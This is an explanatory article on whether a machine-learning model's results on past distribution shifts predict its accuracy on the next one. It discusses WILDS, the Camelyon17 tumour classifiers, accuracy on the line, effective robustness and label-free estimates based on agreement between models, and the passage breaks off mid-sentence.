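# Does a Track Record of Handling Past Distribution Shifts Predict the Next One?

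## What a track record of distribution shifts is

A machine-learning model learns its task from one collection of data and is then used on another. Any difference between the two is a distribution shift. Shifts happen routinely, such as when a hospital buys a new slide scanner, an ecologist hangs a camera in a different forest, or users start asking a chatbot a new style of question. They can also make a model much less accurate. People deciding whether to trust a model somewhere new therefore tend to look at its track record, which is how it coped with earlier shifts, but what they infer from that record can be wrong.

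In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on images from three hospitals to decide whether a small square of lymph-node tissue contains breast cancer. Half the squares contain tumour, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The network was right 93.2% of the time on other squares from the same slides, 84.9% at a fourth hospital and 70.3% at a fifth. Someone who had seen only the first two results might have expected 85% at the fifth hospital, or perhaps 80% with bad luck.

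Some of this was foreseeable, because Koh and colleagues chose the fifth hospital for having images that looked least like the others. The 84.9% is also somewhat inflated, since they stopped training when accuracy at the fourth hospital peaked. But when they moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training data, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so the slides weren't simply harder to read.

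### Distributions, domains and accuracy

A distribution here is the joint probability $P(X, Y)$ of inputs $X$ and correct labels $Y$: how often each sort of tissue image turns up, and how often each sort is a tumour. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines a shift as any change in that joint probability between an old source of data and a new one. A domain is one source with its own distribution, such as one hospital, one camera or one country. Koh and colleagues write the training data as a weighted mixture of domains,

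$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d,$$

and the later data as the same sum with different weights $q_d$. The fifth hospital had weight zero in training. Koh and colleagues call that problem domain generalization, and it is the one that matters most for a model about to move somewhere new.

In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on fresh test data from the training distribution, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on data from a different one. The gap between them reflects both the effect of the shift and any difference in difficulty between the two sets of data. For example, dense wheat is harder to count from a photograph, so a wheat-counting model will score lower in a region where wheat grows densely, even if it trained there. To isolate the effect of the shift, Koh and colleagues prefer to compare the model with one trained on data from the new domain.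 *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, a study of more than 14,000 domain shifts in language tasks, found that large drops in performance were often due to a harder target domain rather than poor robustness.

A track record is a model's set of results on the shifts it has already met, in tests or in use. Some records describe a training recipe rather than a single network. The 70.3% above is an average over ten networks that Koh and colleagues trained in the same way from different random starting points. The ten networks' results at the fifth hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points, so the recipe's record is weaker evidence about any one network than it appears.

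### Kinds of shift

Shifts differ in which part of $P(X, Y)$ moves. The usual kinds are these, with the names they go by in the literature.

| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs (covariate shift) | $P(X)$ | $P(Y \mid X)$ | A new scanner gives every slide a different tint |
| Changed label frequencies (label shift, prior probability shift) | $P(Y)$ | $P(X \mid Y)$ | A specialist clinic sees far more tumours |
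| Changed group sizes (subpopulation shift) | The share of each group | The distribution within each group | Older patients make up more of the intake |
| Changed relation between input and label (concept shift, $Y \mid X$-shift) | $P(Y \mid X)$ | Sometimes $P(X)$ | A clinic redefines the diagnosis |

If only the inputs change, one model can in principle be right everywhere, because the same input still calls for the same answer. Actual models are imperfect, and one may do poorly on the new inputs because it was always weak on inputs like them. A change in the relation between inputs and answers is worse. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues study a classifier that learns from Californian census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 and is then used in Puerto Rico. The two economies differ, so the same job and schooling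 can go with different pay, and a model may have to do worse in one place to do better in the other.

Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables usually cause this last kind of shift. A row in a census table leaves out local wages and politics, whereas a photograph or a sentence mostly contains what one needs to label it, so strong shifts of this kind are less likely in vision and language.

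Real shifts rarely fit one row of the table. A change in the age of patients, for example, will usually alter both the images and the frequency of tumours. The data also don't always show which kind of shift has occurred. Under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), nobody can distinguish changed inputs from changed label frequencies using the data alone. Anyone who describes a coming shift as "just a new scanner" is therefore making a hypothesis about it.

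Any of these shifts can also be natural or synthetic. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls a shift natural if the test images are unmodified, and synthetic if someone has altered existing images to test robustness, for example by adding noise, blur or simulated fog. Synthetic shifts are easy to produce and exactly specified, since an experimenter can apply the same blur to any image at any strength. Natural shifts are the ones a model ultimately has to handle, but they come with no such specification.

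### Core and spurious features

Why would a model cope with one hospital and not another? Part of the answer lies in what it looks at. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, divide an input into core features $x_{\text{core}}$, whose relation to the label holds across domains, and attributes $a$, such as background or staining, whose distribution may differ from place to place. Bayes' theorem then splits the probability of a label into three factors:

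$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y).$$

The first factor is stable, and the last holds the label frequencies. An attribute can cause errors through the middle factor. If it is associated with the label in the training data, it pushes the prediction towards that label, even after the association has gone. Such an attribute is called a spurious feature, or shortcut. Yang and colleagues also allow for attributes that are rare in the training data or missing from it. The model then has to rely on the core features, which it may never have learned well.

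Invented numbers can illustrate the middle factor. Suppose tumours and normal tissue are equally common in training, but 90% of the tumour images and only 10% of the normal ones have a dark stain, which is otherwise unrelated to the tissue. A dark stain then multiplies the odds of tumour by nine. At a hospital that stains everything dark, the stain carries no information about the tissue, but the model still multiplies the odds by nine. If the tissue in a patch favours "normal" by four to one, the model calls the patch a tumour at odds of nine to four.

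Many differences between hospitals leave such marks. *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology*, a review, lists staining, fixation, section thickness and scanner settings among them. Newer models still have this problem. Pathology tools now often start from a foundation model, a large network that has learned general features from unlabelled slides. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, examined 20 of these on slides from the same Camelyon collection that Koh and colleagues used. A simple nearest-neighbour probe of the networks' internal features identified the hospital of origin with a balanced accuracy (the average over classes) between 0.91 and 1.00, about as well as it told tumour from normal tissue. The 20 networks varied widely in how far information about the hospital dominated. Its presence alone does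 no harm, but it does affect predictions. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten such models and traced their mistakes about cancer type to images of other classes from the same medical centre.

### Where records come from

Most published track records come from a few families of benchmarks. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, which contains seven image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs and cartoons. Researchers train on all but one of a dataset's domains, test on the one held out, and repeat this until every domain has been held out. Each round trains a new network, so the track record describes the training method rather than any single model. WILDS, the source of the tumour case, contains ten datasets with shifts from real applications, such as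 new camera traps, new countries in satellite images and new code repositories.

The ImageNet variants are based on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. ImageNetV2 repeats the original collection process with new photographs, ObjectNet shows familiar objects in varied scenes, ImageNet-A keeps only photographs that one network got wrong, and ImageNet-C adds artificial corruptions. LAION-C is a newer set for models trained on images from across the web.

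For language, researchers collect several test sets for the same task. *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) covers five tasks, with one in-distribution and three out-of-distribution datasets for each. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) uses eight datasets for a single task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. After training on 128 examples from one of the eight, OPT 30B, an openly available language model, scored 86.0% on a second dataset and 49.7% on a third, where guessing gives 50%. A researcher who tested only on the second would have reported that the model generalizes. Other benchmarks generate new questions. *ThinkBench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this for reasoning, partly because answers to public tests leak into training data.

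None of these collections is a random sample of the shifts a model will meet. Koh and colleagues included a dataset in WILDS only if its shift caused a substantial drop in performance, and they excluded several real shifts that did little harm. Yuan and colleagues also selected for difficulty. A track record on such benchmarks therefore covers shifts that were chosen because they hurt performance.

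The remaining source is results from the places where people use a model or plan to. These are often better than benchmarks would suggest. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry*, a classifier reached an AUC of 0.980 on new patients at the laboratory that supplied its training data, and 0.993 and 0.951 at two outside laboratories. (AUC is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one.) The lung-cancer model in *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model for lung cancer biomarker* had an AUC of 0.870 over 1,484 slides from outside cohorts. Its AUC ranged from 0.884 for one cohort and scanner down to 0.808 and 0.772 at two other institutions. Those two institutions supplied only 76 and 95 slides, so chance may explain part of the difference, but a similar hospital would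 be unwise to expect 0.870.

### What "predict" can mean

To ask whether a record predicts the next shift is to ask one of at least three things, and the answers can come apart.

A hospital about to install a tumour classifier needs to know whether its accuracy will stay high enough for safe use. A buyer choosing between two classifiers only needs to know whether the one that has done better so far will keep doing better. A third question is whether a model did better on past shifts than its ordinary test accuracy predicted, and whether it will do so again. Models with higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy also tend to have higher out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, a pattern called accuracy on the line, so ordinary test accuracy accounts for part of any good record. Taori and colleagues call the margin above the accuracy predicted this way effective robustness.

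In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a new test set, ImageNetV2, by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could, and then ran existing models on it. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, with the best model dropping from 83% to 72%, but the models' ranking barely changed. The old scores were therefore a poor guide to accuracy on the new test set, though they still nearly always identified the better model.

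The table below uses invented numbers for four models that have been through two shifts and are about to face a third. Suppose, for simplicity, that a typical model loses 6 points of its ID accuracy on the first shift, 10 on the second and 20 on the third. The number in brackets is the surplus, which is how far a model's accuracy is above or below what we would expect from those losses. Safe use requires 75% accuracy.

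| Model | ID accuracy | Shift 1 (past) | Shift 2 (past) | Shift 3 (next) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 | 90 (0) | 86 (0) | 76 (0) |
| B | 92 | 89 (+3) | 85 (+3) | 70 (−2) |
| C | 90 | 83 (−1) | 79 (−1) | 66 (−4) |
| D | 84 | 80 (+2) | 77 (+3) | 68 (+4) |

The track record is a misleading guide to whether a model will clear 75% on the next shift. All four models cleared it on both past shifts, but only A does so again. The record predicts the models' ranking well, since five of the six pairs keep their order and only C and D change places. Whether it predicts a model's surplus over expected performance depends on the model. B and D both beat expectations on both past shifts, but only D does so again. D has the most dependable surplus but still misses the safety requirement by seven points, while A, the only model the hospital could use, never beat expectations.

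The three questions are sensitive to different factors. A severe shift that takes 20 points off every model's accuracy ruins a forecast of the level but doesn't change the order. The surplus also removes the effect of ID accuracy, so it is the hardest of the three to predict, but it also tests whether the record was worth collecting. If past surpluses don't predict future ones, a fresh test set from the training distribution would have ranked the models about as well as the record did.

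## Predicting accuracy after a shift from ordinary test accuracy

A fresh test set from the training distribution is much easier to get than a track record, so it helps to know how much in-distribution (ID) accuracy predicts by itself. On many shifts, it predicts out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy almost completely. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared thousands of models and found that those with the same ID accuracy often had almost the same OOD accuracy, even when they worked in completely different ways. It also found a few shifts, including the tumour classifiers' move to a fifth hospital, where ID accuracy predicted OOD accuracy poorly.

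Older theory gave no reason to expect such regularity. For a model $f$, a training distribution $D$ and a new distribution $D'$, it supplies bounds of the form

$$|\text{acc}_D(f) - \text{acc}_{D'}(f)| \le d(D, D'),$$

where $d$ is a distance between the two distributions. If the distance is large, the bound allows almost any OOD accuracy. Two models that tie on ordinary test data could then be far apart on the new data.

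### How the experiment worked

For each pair of distributions, Miller and colleagues trained many models on samples from $D$, varying the type of model, its settings, the random seed and the amount of training data. They measured each model's accuracy on one test set from $D$ and another from $D'$. They then plotted each model as a point, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical one, and checked how closely the points followed a straight line.

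They trained more than 3,000 models and ran about 100,000 evaluations, many of them on snapshots saved during training. Most of the models were neural networks, but some were older types, such as random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an image by finding the most similar training images. Many of the tests used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The table gives some of the fits. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in OOD performance that the line accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit.

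| Training data | New data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the original collection process | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes with images from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | The CIFAR-10 test images with simulated fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
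| Camera-trap photos | New cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| Camera-trap photos | New cameras, networks trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

The satellite result is the most impressive of these, because the shift is natural and combines a change of year with a change of region. The models had to label land use in images from later years, and their score was their accuracy in their worst of five world regions, generally Africa. The camera-trap fits are looser. Miller and colleagues scored those models by macro F1, an average over species that gives rare species as much weight as common ones. Many species had ten or fewer test photos, so noise in the scores probably accounts for some of the scatter.

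Much of what engineers do to improve a model moved it along the line but not off it. Changing a network's size, training it for longer, and giving it anywhere from 1% to 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images all had this effect. A network trained on little data did badly on both test sets, but its two accuracies still fell on the line.

### Why the axes are stretched

Accuracy can't go below 0% or above 100%, so on ordinary axes a straight-line trend can hold only over a limited range. Miller and colleagues therefore plotted the probit of each accuracy, $\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The probit is 0 at 50% accuracy, about 1 at 84% and about 2 at 97.7%. This stretches the scale near its ends, so going from 98% to 99% covers about ten times as much of the axis as going from 50% to 51%.

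The choice of axis scale matters most when accuracies span a wide range. For ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.2, $R^2$ was 0.98 on linear axes and 1.0, after rounding, on probit axes. A logit scale, which takes the logarithm of the odds of being right, works about as well as a probit scale.

The line then has the form

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = a \cdot \Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + b.$$

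If the slope $a$ is 0.9 and the intercept $b$ is −0.3, a model with 90% ID accuracy, which has a probit of 1.28, has a predicted probit of $0.9 \times 1.28 - 0.3 \approx 0.85$ on the new data. $\Phi(0.85)$ is about 0.80, so we should expect about 80% accuracy. On the same line, a model with 80% ID accuracy falls to 68%, and one with 95% falls to 88%. The loss shrinks from 12 points to 10 and then 7 as ID accuracy rises from 80% to 90% and then 95%, so a better model may look more robust when it is only higher on the same line.

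### A line ranks models but doesn't fix the level

Each shift has its own slope and intercept. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) fitted lines to several of the same shifts, mostly using neural networks from Miller and colleagues' collection. The last column below applies each line to a model with 90% ID accuracy, whether or not any real model reaches that accuracy on the task.

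| New data | Slope | Intercept | Expected OOD accuracy at 90% ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later satellite images | 0.952 | −0.163 | 85% |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.946 | −0.309 | 82% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 | −0.216 | 81% |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.834 | −0.228 | 80% |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | −0.287 | 76% |
| CIFAR-10 with snow | 0.762 | −0.289 | 75% |

All the slopes are positive, so on each of these shifts the model with the higher ID accuracy should also do better on the new data. That is enough to choose between two classifiers. But the expected drop in accuracy ranges from 5 to 15 points across the shifts. It differs by about 5 points even between CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, which were both attempts to repeat the collection of CIFAR-10. A model that scored 81% on CIFAR-10.1 would probably fall short of 80% on CIFAR-10.2, although both fits are nearly perfect.

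This method also can't fit the line for a shift before it happens, because it needs labelled data from the new distribution. Anyone who has that data can measure the model's accuracy directly. Miller and colleagues think that finding a line on one shift makes it reasonable to expect lines on similar shifts. That expectation is about how the models rank, and it doesn't specify the next line's slope or intercept.

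The ranking of models isn't quite certain either. Miller and colleagues conjecture that, on shifts such as CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, every model trained the ordinary way (by empirical risk minimization) falls within one percentage point of the curve. Two models with almost equal ID accuracy could therefore still swap ranks after the shift.

Miller and colleagues also describe an easy way to get a model above the line. For a ten-class model with 90% ID and 80% OOD accuracy, replacing half its answers with random guesses lowers ID accuracy to 50% and OOD accuracy to 45%. The line from the worked example predicts 38% OOD accuracy for a model with 50% ID accuracy, so the altered model has an effective robustness of +7 points. This happens because mixing in guesses moves a model along a path that is straight on ordinary axes but curved on probit axes. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend that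 anyone claiming a gain in robustness report both accuracies as well as the distance from the line.

### Shifts on which the line fails

The worst exception was Camelyon17, the lymph-node data from the opening case, where the fitted line had an $R^2$ of only 0.40. Models with 95% ordinary test accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital, so a hospital that picked one of them by that measure could have ended up anywhere in that range.

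Miller and colleagues tested several possible explanations for the scatter. They trained each model ten times and averaged the results, which should remove scatter caused by the luck of individual training runs, but $R^2$ was 0.39. With pretraining on ImageNet, it was only 0.05. Stopping each run when accuracy on held-out data from the training hospitals peaked, and then averaging, raised it to 0.77. Randomly varying the colours of the training images, to imitate differences in staining, also gave 0.77, and averaging ten such runs gave 0.95. However, all the models trained with varied colours had fairly high ID accuracy, and weaker ones might not follow the same line.

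Some of the scatter may come from the test set, whose 85,054 tissue patches were taken from only ten slides. Patches from the same slide resemble each other. To test the effect of such repetition, Miller and colleagues built test sets of 10,000 images of aeroplanes and cats by altering copies of a few original photographs. With one or two originals per class, the linear relationship between ordinary and shifted accuracy almost disappeared. As they added originals, $R^2$ rose from 0.66 to 0.94. If the same thing happens with tissue, some of the scatter is specific to those ten slides, and the models might rank differently on another ten from the same hospital.

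The ID test set needs care too, because an inflated ID score can hide differences that would have predicted OOD performance. An early version of the camera-trap data divided photographs from the training cameras at random between training and testing. Cameras take photographs in bursts, so the same animal in the same pose often appeared in both sets. Fine-tuned networks had similarly high ID scores, but their scores on new cameras varied widely. The looser but real trend in the table above comes from a later version, which divides the photographs by date. Some other settings also changed between the two experiments, but Miller and colleagues are confident that the split was the main cause of the difference.

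A more recent exception concerns provenance shift, in which the label frequencies of individual data sources change. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) compared worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the group a model handles worst) before and after such shifts, and found no strong correlation across five training runs. This is weak evidence against a linear trend across more varied models, because runs that differ only in their random seed may have ID scores too close together to reveal one. It does suggest that ID scores are a poor way to choose among reruns of one recipe. OOD worst-group accuracy did change linearly with the size of the change in label frequencies, and the paper recommends estimating that relationship with a stress test before release.

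### A model that produces the line

Why should a random forest and a neural network lose the same amount of accuracy? Miller and colleagues offer a simplified case in which one can derive the line. There are two equally common classes, with labels $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. Each input $x$ has $d$ coordinates and follows a normal distribution around a class centre:

$$x \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu,\ \sigma^2 I).$$

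The data thus form two round clouds of width $\sigma$, centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ guesses the sign of $\theta^\top x$. Its accuracy is

$$\text{acc}_D(\theta) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top \mu}{\|\theta\|\sigma}\right).$$

The quantity in brackets is the distance from a cloud's centre to the decision boundary, in units of the cloud's width. The probit of accuracy equals this distance, so in this setting the probit scale follows from the geometry.

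The shift changes the centre and the width:

$$\mu' = \alpha\mu + \beta\Delta, \qquad \sigma' = \gamma\sigma.$$

Here $\alpha$ rescales the useful signal, $\gamma$ rescales the noise, and $\Delta$ is a random direction of length one in which the centre also moves, by an amount $\beta$. Substituting these into the formula for accuracy gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{D'}(\theta)) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_D(\theta)) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\|\theta\|}.$$

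The first term is a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$, the same for every classifier. The second pushes individual classifiers off it, by an amount that depends on how far $\theta$ and $\Delta$ point the same way. In many dimensions two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the push is small. Specifically, with probability at least $1 - \delta$ its size is at most

$$\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}.$$

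The bound is tighter in higher dimensions. If $\beta/(\gamma\sigma)$ is 1 and $\delta$ is 0.05, a model with a predicted OOD accuracy of 80% on the line will be within about a quarter of a percentage point of that when there are 100,000 coordinates. With 100 coordinates, its accuracy could be anywhere from 72% to 87%.

The derivation therefore yields a line if the number of dimensions is high, the noise changes in overall size but not in shape, and the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the classifier has learned. A classifier trained only on data from $D$ meets the last condition because $\Delta$ is random here. If any condition fails, the models may no longer fall on a line. For example, an adversary who knows the models can choose a $\Delta$ that hurts particular ones, and pretraining data that resemble the new distribution can carry information about $\Delta$ and lift a model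 above the line.

Miller and colleagues used real images to test the condition on the noise. They first added independent noise to every pixel of CIFAR-10, which changes the shape of the variation because neighbouring pixels in a photograph normally vary together. The line fitted poorly, with an $R^2$ of 0.44. When they added noise that covaried across pixels in the same pattern as the photographs, $R^2$ rose to 0.93, consistent with the theory.

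The theory covers only linear classifiers and two classes, and its line has no intercept, whereas all the fitted lines above have negative ones. Its assumption of an unrelated direction is also doubtful for shifts between hospitals, since a classifier may have learned to use the stain. In that case $\theta^\top\Delta$ needn't be small, and it will vary with how heavily each model relies on the stain. This would produce scatter like that seen on Camelyon17 and explain why varying the colours in training helped, although Miller and colleagues did not establish it as the cause.

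Another theory, by Mania and Sra, doesn't require normal distributions. It assumes instead, as Baek and colleagues describe it, that a weaker model will rarely be right where a stronger one is wrong. If models' mistakes roughly follow this pattern, a new mix of examples is unlikely to change which models are more accurate. Some shifts do reverse the line, so that models with higher ID accuracy have lower accuracy after the shift. This happens when the higher ID accuracy comes from heavier use of a shortcut. Critics also argue that the choice of benchmarks creates some of the lines. Later sections discuss both points.

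### Does progress on ImageNet carry over to other tasks?

All the lines so far compare performance on the same task with different data. They don't show whether a network with a high ImageNet score will do well on other image tasks. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested this in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* by fine-tuning 19 networks, with ImageNet accuracies between 57% and 83%, on each of six practical tasks. Fine-tuning means continuing a network's training on labelled examples of the new task. The tasks were recognizing animals in camera-trap photos, grading diabetic eye disease, locating proteins in microscope images, detecting melanoma, diagnosing disease in cassava leaves, and classifying land use in satellite images.

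Much of the apparently strong trends across all 19 networks came from the oldest and weakest ones. Among networks above 70% on ImageNet, the slope was 0.05 or less on four of the six tasks, with scores on a scale from 0 to 100. This means that a network scoring ten points higher on ImageNet would be expected to gain half a point or less on the task. The slope was 0.11 for camera traps and 0.29 for proteins. The protein result is odd because protein images look nothing like those in ImageNet.

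A trend might be flat only because the task is too easy to separate the networks. That probably explains the satellite task, where every network above 60% on ImageNet scored over 98.5%. It doesn't explain the flat trend on the eye disease task, where scores could still improve. Stronger colour and geometric alterations of the training images raised the score by about 0.03, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the clinicians, but newer architectures brought no significant gain.

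These results are compatible with accuracy on the line, because Fang and colleagues gave each network labelled data from the new task, usually with new classes, and their camera-trap test used the same camera locations as the training data. But the results do limit how useful an ImageNet score is. Earlier work had found strong correlations on 12 other datasets, but Fang and colleagues found that all the images in those datasets, like ImageNet's, came from the web.

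They also tried predicting a network's score on one task from its average score on the other five. This average added significant information beyond ImageNet accuracy on every task but the satellite one. So results on practical tasks can provide information about a network that ImageNet accuracy doesn't, at least when the network is fine-tuned for each task.

For language models the closest counterpart uses loss, which measures how little probability a model gives to the correct text. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied more than 6,000 snapshots of language models and found that loss on one dataset predicts loss on another along a smooth curve:

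$$L_y \approx K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y.$$

$L_x$ and $L_y$ are the losses on the two datasets, $E_x$ and $E_y$ are the lowest losses that models with that training data can reach, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted constants. The pretraining data largely determined the curve. Changing the model size, the training settings, or even the architecture, from a transformer to Mamba, made little difference. Two models trained on the same text to the same loss should therefore do about equally well on a new task, but a model trained on different text may follow a different curve.

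A predictable loss doesn't imply useful accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the Mamba models' losses followed the curve even though their accuracy was never better than chance.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Someone about to use a model in a new place often has plenty of inputs but no correct answers, or labels, for them. Baek and colleagues found a way to estimate the line without labels. The agreement of two models is the fraction of inputs on which they give the same answer, so it can be measured without knowing which answers are correct. Baek and colleagues plotted the agreement of pairs of models on new data against the same pairs' agreement on ordinary test data, again on probit axes, and compared the result with the line for accuracy.

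When models' accuracy after a shift was close to a linear function of their ordinary test accuracy, their agreement after the shift was also close to a linear function of their ordinary agreement, with almost the same slope and intercept. The slopes for accuracy and agreement were 0.946 and 0.972 on ImageNetV2, and 0.952 and 0.954 on the satellite images. When accuracy didn't follow a line, as on Camelyon17, agreement didn't either. Baek and colleagues call this pattern "agreement on the line".

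The simpler of their two methods fits a line to how often many pairs of models agree on ordinary and new images, then applies that line to a model's known ID accuracy. Suppose pairs that agree on 90% of ordinary images agree on 80% of new ones, and pairs that agree on 80% of ordinary images agree on 68% of new ones. Up to rounding, those points lie on the line from the earlier example, with slope 0.9 and intercept −0.3. We would expect a model with 95% ID accuracy to be right on about 88% of the new images, without having labelled any of them. The other method, ALine-D, also uses how often the particular model agrees with each of the others.

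ALine-D's estimates were off by an average of 1.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1, 1.3 on the satellite images and 2.1 on ImageNetV2. The errors were larger on CIFAR-10.2, at 3.9 points, and on the camera traps and Camelyon17, at about 5.0 and 5.5. Baek and colleagues could anticipate the large errors in the last two cases because the agreement points were scattered. That scatter is useful to someone without labels because it is a sign that ID accuracy may be a bad guide to the best model.

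Nobody can fully explain why this works. Two models can agree because both are right or because both make the same mistake, so agreement could in principle stay high while accuracy fell sharply. The match in slope and intercept holds for neural networks but not for random forests or other older methods. It seems to require models whose mistakes on new data overlap by the right amount.

This becomes a practical problem with foundation models, because people often make several versions by lightly fine-tuning a single base model. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compared ways of making such versions differ. Starting the final layer from different random values worked. Shuffling the training data, or using different subsets of it, left the versions agreeing too often on new data, so the agreement line underestimated the loss of accuracy. For versions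 of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, predictions of accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images were off by an average of 15% of the true accuracy with random final layers and 37% with shuffled data. The method also failed on foundation models that had not been fine-tuned.

Language models fine-tuned on the same task from different base models, including GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, fell on the same line relating ordinary test accuracy to accuracy after a shift. This seems to conflict with Mayilvahanan and colleagues' finding that pretraining data determined the curve. Fine-tuning may have evened out the differences, or the base models may have been pretrained on similar text, as *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* suggests.

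### Where label-free estimates fail

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, ran the widest comparison of such methods, testing ten of them on 29 OOD datasets and 1,444 trained models. Besides agreement, the methods used signals such as a model's confidence in its answers, or whether an answer stays the same after small changes to the image. Yu and colleagues used rank correlation to measure how well each method ordered the models, where 1 is the correct order, 0 is no relation and −1 is the exact reverse.

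| New data | Rank correlation for agreement | Methods above 0.7, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 0.991 | 9 |
| Later satellite images | 0.859 | 4 |
| New camera traps | 0.508 | 0 |
| CelebA, blond men | 0.162 | 0 |
| CheXpert, worst patient group | −0.530 | 1 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | −0.637 | 2 |

Synthetic corruptions, on which most earlier studies had relied, were among the easiest cases. On Camelyon17, the agreement method ranked models nearly backwards. Baek and colleagues had reported an average error of 5.5 points there, which seemed tolerable, though they used a different set of models. Accuracy estimates can be roughly right and still be useless for choosing between models.

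The methods did worst on groups defined by strong spurious correlations. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, the task is to tell whether someone has blond hair. Nearly all the blond people in the training data are women, so models learn to treat a male face as evidence against blond hair. When Yu and colleagues tested the models on blond men, they tended to answer "not blond" with high confidence, so any method that takes confidence as a sign of accuracy will overestimate how accurate they are. Methods based on agreement between models have the same problem, because models that have learned the same shortcut will agree on the same wrong answer.

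To test whether narrow groups alone make the methods fail, Yu and colleagues applied five of them to single categories of PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. These groups are also narrow, but they aren't defined by a strong spurious correlation. Agreement's rank correlation stayed between 0.68 and 0.92, which suggests that the spurious correlation is the main problem. The spurious groups provide less evidence than the benchmark's overall size suggests, with 30 models per dataset and only 180 portraits of blond men. Two of the ten methods also assume that label frequencies barely change, so they would be expected to fail on these groups.

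*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that existing methods are unreliable because they take all their evidence from the model being evaluated. It adds a foundation model as a second source of evidence. This should help with a blond man if the foundation model has learned to recognize blond hair on anyone, but not if it relies on the same shortcut as the evaluated model.

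## What results on past shifts add to ordinary test accuracy

Where in-distribution (ID) accuracy already predicts out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy well, a track record is worth collecting only if it separates models that score alike on ordinary tests, which it sometimes does. Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned more than 31,000 image classifiers and found that accuracy on other domains of the same task was the best predictor of accuracy on a new domain, even after they adjusted for ID accuracy. But good results on artificially altered images add little, and among snapshots or reruns of a single model, one that beats expectations on one test may well fall short on the next.

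### Measuring the surplus

Suppose a shift takes one model from 80% accuracy to 75%, and another from 90% to 76%. The second model is still slightly more accurate, but it lost 14 points and the first lost only 5. Taori and colleagues use this example to argue that accuracy on the new data is a poor measure of robustness, because it also depends on how good the model was to begin with. Their measure, effective robustness, compares a model with others of the same ID accuracy:

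$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)).$$

Here $\beta(x)$ is the OOD accuracy that the fitted line predicts for a model with ID accuracy $x$. The example line from the previous section, with slope 0.9 and intercept −0.3, predicts 68% for the first model and 80% for the second, so their effective robustness is about +7 points and about −4 points, respectively.

A surplus of this kind isn't always worth having. Taori and colleagues also define relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy when someone modifies a model $f$ to make a new model $f'$:

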